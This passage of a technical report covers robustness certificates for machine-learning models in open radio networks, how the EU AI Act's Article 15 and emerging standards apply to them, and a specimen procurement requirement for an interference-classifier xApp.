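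An attacker can make certification fail on purpose, so the fallback rule for uncertified answers must be safe even if it applies for hours. Leaving every cell switched on only wastes energy. An intrusion detector has no equally safe fallback, because blocking uncertified traffic lets an attacker cut off legitimate users, and admitting it lets intruders in.

### Certifying while the network runs

In *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose treating certification as a continuous process instead of a proof completed before deployment. Each output would carry a small record with, for example, its certified radius or a warning that the model abstained. The perturbation sets would use physical quantities such as the signal-to-noise ratio. A lookup table would indicate, from current channel and workload measurements, whether a certificate is still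 valid and, if not, which fallback to use.

This would address some of the problems with changing conditions. A certificate computed for a 30 dB link would lapse when the link fell to 20 dB, and the receiver could switch to a conventional code. This approach would also fit the NIST and ISO guidance that Cullen and colleagues cite, which treats risk management as continuous.

The proposal includes no experiment, and parts of it would weaken the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suggest deriving the records from confidence estimates or from disagreement between decoders, neither of which is a proof. An attacker could find inputs on which a model is confident and wrong, or on which several decoders make the same mistake. Records based on such signals should therefore not share a name with records based on proven bounds.

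Sending the records with the outputs also conflicts with the advice to show certificates only to trusted programs, because a malicious xApp might read them in the shared data layer. The lookup table depends on measurements that an attacker may be able to falsify. A hacked phone that reports a strong signal on a weak link could keep an expired certificate in force, so the operator would have to measure the link in a way the phone cannot influence.

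## What laws and standards ask for in critical infrastructure

Laws, standards and contracts determine whether an operator has to build checks like these. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act of 2024, which places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Few of the network models discussed so far seem to belong to that class, and even for those that do, the Act sets no numerical requirement for accuracy or robustness.

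### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text of the main provision. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. More specific duties follow, and they correspond to different measures:

- **Accuracy.** The provider, meaning the company that develops or sells the system, must state its accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. Clean accuracy on a test set would fit this.
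- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. This resembles natural disturbance, for which a probabilistic measure is suitable.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its outputs. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

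The Act therefore puts what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness mostly under cybersecurity. A provider who tests a model only with random noise may have good evidence that it is robust in the legal sense but almost none that it resists attacks. The provider also has to declare only the model's accuracy, so a buyer could learn that a jamming detector is right on 99% of unaltered inputs without learning that a simple attack defeats it nearly every time.

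Article 15 lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, but it does not make attack tests or proofs compulsory, so a provider might rely on access controls or a detector instead. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". This provision does not name cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether it covers benchmarks for adversarial inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions.

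Another difficulty is that the word "unauthorised" is ambiguous in open radio networks. An rApp with permission to write performance figures might alter them to mislead another model. It could be considered authorised, because it is misusing access it was given, or unauthorised, because nobody permitted it to change the other model's outputs. A contract can avoid this ambiguity by naming approved apps among the possible attackers.

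### Which network models count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this category covers a system only if the operator using it has official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same program could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another.

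The draft's example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is one that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The table compares the European Commission's examples and exclusions with the network models from earlier sections.

| Model | Closest example or rule in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecaster | Predicting network load | Not high-risk |
| Scheduler, antenna selection, power saving | Optimising the network | Not high-risk, unless failure endangers people |
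| Translating intents, sorting trouble tickets | Adapting the network to customers' needs, managing tickets | Not high-risk |
| Intrusion detector | Systems used only for cybersecurity | Not high-risk |
| Interference classifier | None | Probably not high-risk, with the same exception |

The exception comes from a law the EU adopted in July 2026, two months after the draft guidelines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency. But it also counts a system as a safety component if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

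The program that switches off cells is meant to save energy, but a wrong decision at a busy hour could stop someone from calling an ambulance. The draft guidelines contain arguments both for and against classifying it as high-risk. They treat a forecaster of electricity imbalances as not high-risk, even though its errors could disturb the supply, because the link to any harm is indirect. They also exclude a tool that analyses road traffic, partly because it does not itself trigger changes that affect safety. But the power-saving program does trigger changes itself, and the draft lists delayed ambulances among the possible harms of a system that controls road traffic. On balance, a program that switches cells off without human approval has a weaker case for exclusion than one that only forecasts load.

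A model can also become high-risk as part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. The July law largely exempts radio equipment from this rule. An outside assessment does not make a product's AI high-risk if it is required only because of risks such as interference with other spectrum users, and those risks do not affect health and safety.

### Dates and draft standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July law moved them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so a delay in the supporting standards will not automatically move them.

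A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An xApp that a private operator installs in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act for years. The rule refers to changes in design, so it is open to dispute whether retraining counts.

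The July law also treats a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, as satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the system meets certain conditions in that act. The duties on accuracy and robustness still apply.

Providers will look to harmonised standards for the missing detail. These are European standards written at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it has met the corresponding duty, which is called a presumption of conformity.

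The draft most relevant to attacks is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems. The European standards body CEN sent it to its members for comment in May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 15 July. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, the draft covers adversarial examples and provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal". One such goal might be that no change of up to 0.05 per measurement can hide a jammer. Since the criteria apply to a given goal, the provider may well still choose the 0.05 limit.

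Work on accuracy and robustness is less advanced. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows that the Commission requested standards on the two as separate items, both to be part of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. The series has since changed. DIN still lists its second part as "Accuracy and robustness" but describes the contents as transparency, which is also the part's title in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Another project entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives accuracy its own fourth part. Work on that part began on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the duties for Annex III systems apply. These entries do not show where robustness will be covered.

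The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists a standard on quality management for the AI Act as finished, and the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development. Quality management concerns how a company works, so a provider could follow such a standard closely and still sell a model with low robust accuracy.

### Guidance on methods and security

International standards give more guidance on choosing a method. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. Roughly, statistical methods estimate performance from samples, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods observe how the model behaves in trials. The second part of the series covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence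 (AI)*.

Of these standards, this one comes closest to calling for a proof, but it is a methodology. It can guide an engineer who has decided to prove that a classifier's label stays the same over a box of inputs. The engineer has to get the size of the box elsewhere, since it depends on the network and the attacker.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the draft of a standard now in force as EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* says its requirements cover a system from design to end of life. Because the standard is a baseline for every kind of AI system, it can hardly specify how far an attacker might shift the error rate of a radio link.

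Two other bodies can help a buyer describe the attacker. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, the source of the white-box and black-box categories used earlier, provides a vocabulary and discusses the limits of current defences, but it does not set a required level of robustness. The O-RAN Alliance's access rules for xApps determine which programs can reach an input. These rules make some attacks harder, but a model that fails on altered inputs will still fail if one gets through.

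### Two meanings of "certified"

In law and industry, certification usually means that an assessor has found that a product or organisation meets a set of requirements. In the earlier sections, a certificate meant a proof about one model's outputs over one perturbation set. An assessor could certify a company that tests its models and records the results, even if the results are poor, and could fail a model that has a valid proof if its documentation is incomplete.

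Retraining a model on last month's traffic immediately invalidates its mathematical robustness certificate, but an assessor's certificate for the company that retrained it may remain valid. The AI Act lets providers of the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so there may be no outside assessor.

TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, introduced a certification of the kind an assessor issues in October 2026. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports that ten operators are founding participants in the Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which TM Forum developed with the consultancy Accenture. The certification covers policy, people, process and platform controls, and operators must produce evidence that the controls work.

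In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communications providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that a network can be at "Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted". Level 4 is the second-highest on the industry's scale for autonomous networks. Lupo wants operators to be able to reconstruct which agent took an action, what it changed and whether it had permission.

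Such records explain decisions a system has already made, whereas a robustness proof bounds what the system will do on future inputs. However, the records can reveal problems that the proof leaves out, such as an agent using the wrong account or acting on outdated data. At a TM Forum hackathon in October, the winning team built a system that stops autonomous operations when they exceed preset limits and asks a person to approve the decision. This is closer to a worst-case guarantee if the limits are right and the system does not depend on data the attacker can alter.

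Terje Jensen, a security officer at the Norwegian telecom operator Telenor, said that the company had tested using advanced AI models to look for vulnerabilities in software. They found a number of them, though not all were critical or exploitable. He values the models because they can try very unlikely scenarios that a human tester would dismiss. Telenor also asks suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a patch is ready, so that it can take other precautions in the meantime.

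Aircraft equipment needs official approval before use, and a mathematical certificate could become part of the assessor's evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied formal methods as a way to support approval of components that contain trained models. The EU's AI Act leaves this process mostly unchanged. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules, without interfering with existing authorities and procedures.

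Some aviation models, such as the collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition, are also unusually easy to verify. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and finds that scaling to large models and testing in real conditions are persistent problems. The review leaves out cybersecurity, and an operator should be careful about borrowing aviation's methods to protect against attacks. A verifier can treat sensor error and an attacker's changes alike, but the limits on sensor error come from measurements of the sensor, while the limits on an attacker depend on what the operator's computer network prevents.

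### A specimen requirement for an xApp

The interference classifier that uses four radio measurements instead of an image is a good candidate for a precise requirement, because models with few inputs are easier to verify. The numbers below are illustrative, and each measurement ranges from 0 to 1.

| Part | Requirement | What existing texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Changes of up to 0.05 to each measurement, all at once, by an attacker who knows the model | Article 15 mentions adversarial examples but sets no limits; the O-RAN Alliance's rules restrict access to the data |
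| Measure | Certified accuracy, reported separately for jammed and clear links, using the same check that runs in operation | The AI Act requires a declaration of accuracy; ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a methodology for proofs |
| Threshold | At least 95% at a radius of 0.05 and 80% at a radius of 0.10 | "Appropriate level" |
| Confidence | No probability of error in each proof; 95% confidence that each share holds for traffic like the test sample | Article 15 gives no figure |
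| Fallback | If the check fails, the base station acts as if a jammer were present; staff receive an alert if this happens in over 10% of decisions in an hour | Article 15 suggests backup or fail-safe plans but does not require them |

The limit of 0.05 needs a physical basis. Suppose a second receiver, which the attacker cannot reach, agrees with the first to within 0.025 on every measurement. The controller rejects any stored value that differs from the second receiver's by more than 0.025. An accepted value can then be at most 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05 from the original. If the receivers sometimes disagree by more, the operator has to measure how often, because the proof does not cover those cases.

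The two thresholds protect against different attacks. If an input arrives with a certified radius of more than 0.05, an attacker within the limit has not changed its label. But the attacker could still push an input towards the decision boundary until it loses its certificate. Inputs that start with a radius of more than 0.10 stay certified, so under the second threshold such an attacker can force the fallback on at most about 20% of inputs. An attacker who ignores the limit could force the fallback every time by writing absurd values, although the comparison with the second receiver would expose this. The fallback, in which the base station adjusts its encoding to the state of the link, therefore has to be acceptable for hours.

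With 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs for each label, the classifier would need at least 962 successes, rather than 950, to show with the required confidence that the true share is at least 95%. For the 80% threshold, it would need 822. Separate figures for jammed and clear links prevent a classifier that always answers "clear" from passing. The supplier would have to repeat the test after each retraining, using a verifier that allows for rounding in the deployed model.

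This xApp would probably not count as high-risk under the draft guidelines, so the operator would have to write the requirement into its purchase contract. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical operators may use procurement documents to demand compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing their official status. That would make Article 15 a contractual requirement, but the supplier could still choose the perturbation set and the threshold unless the operator specified them.
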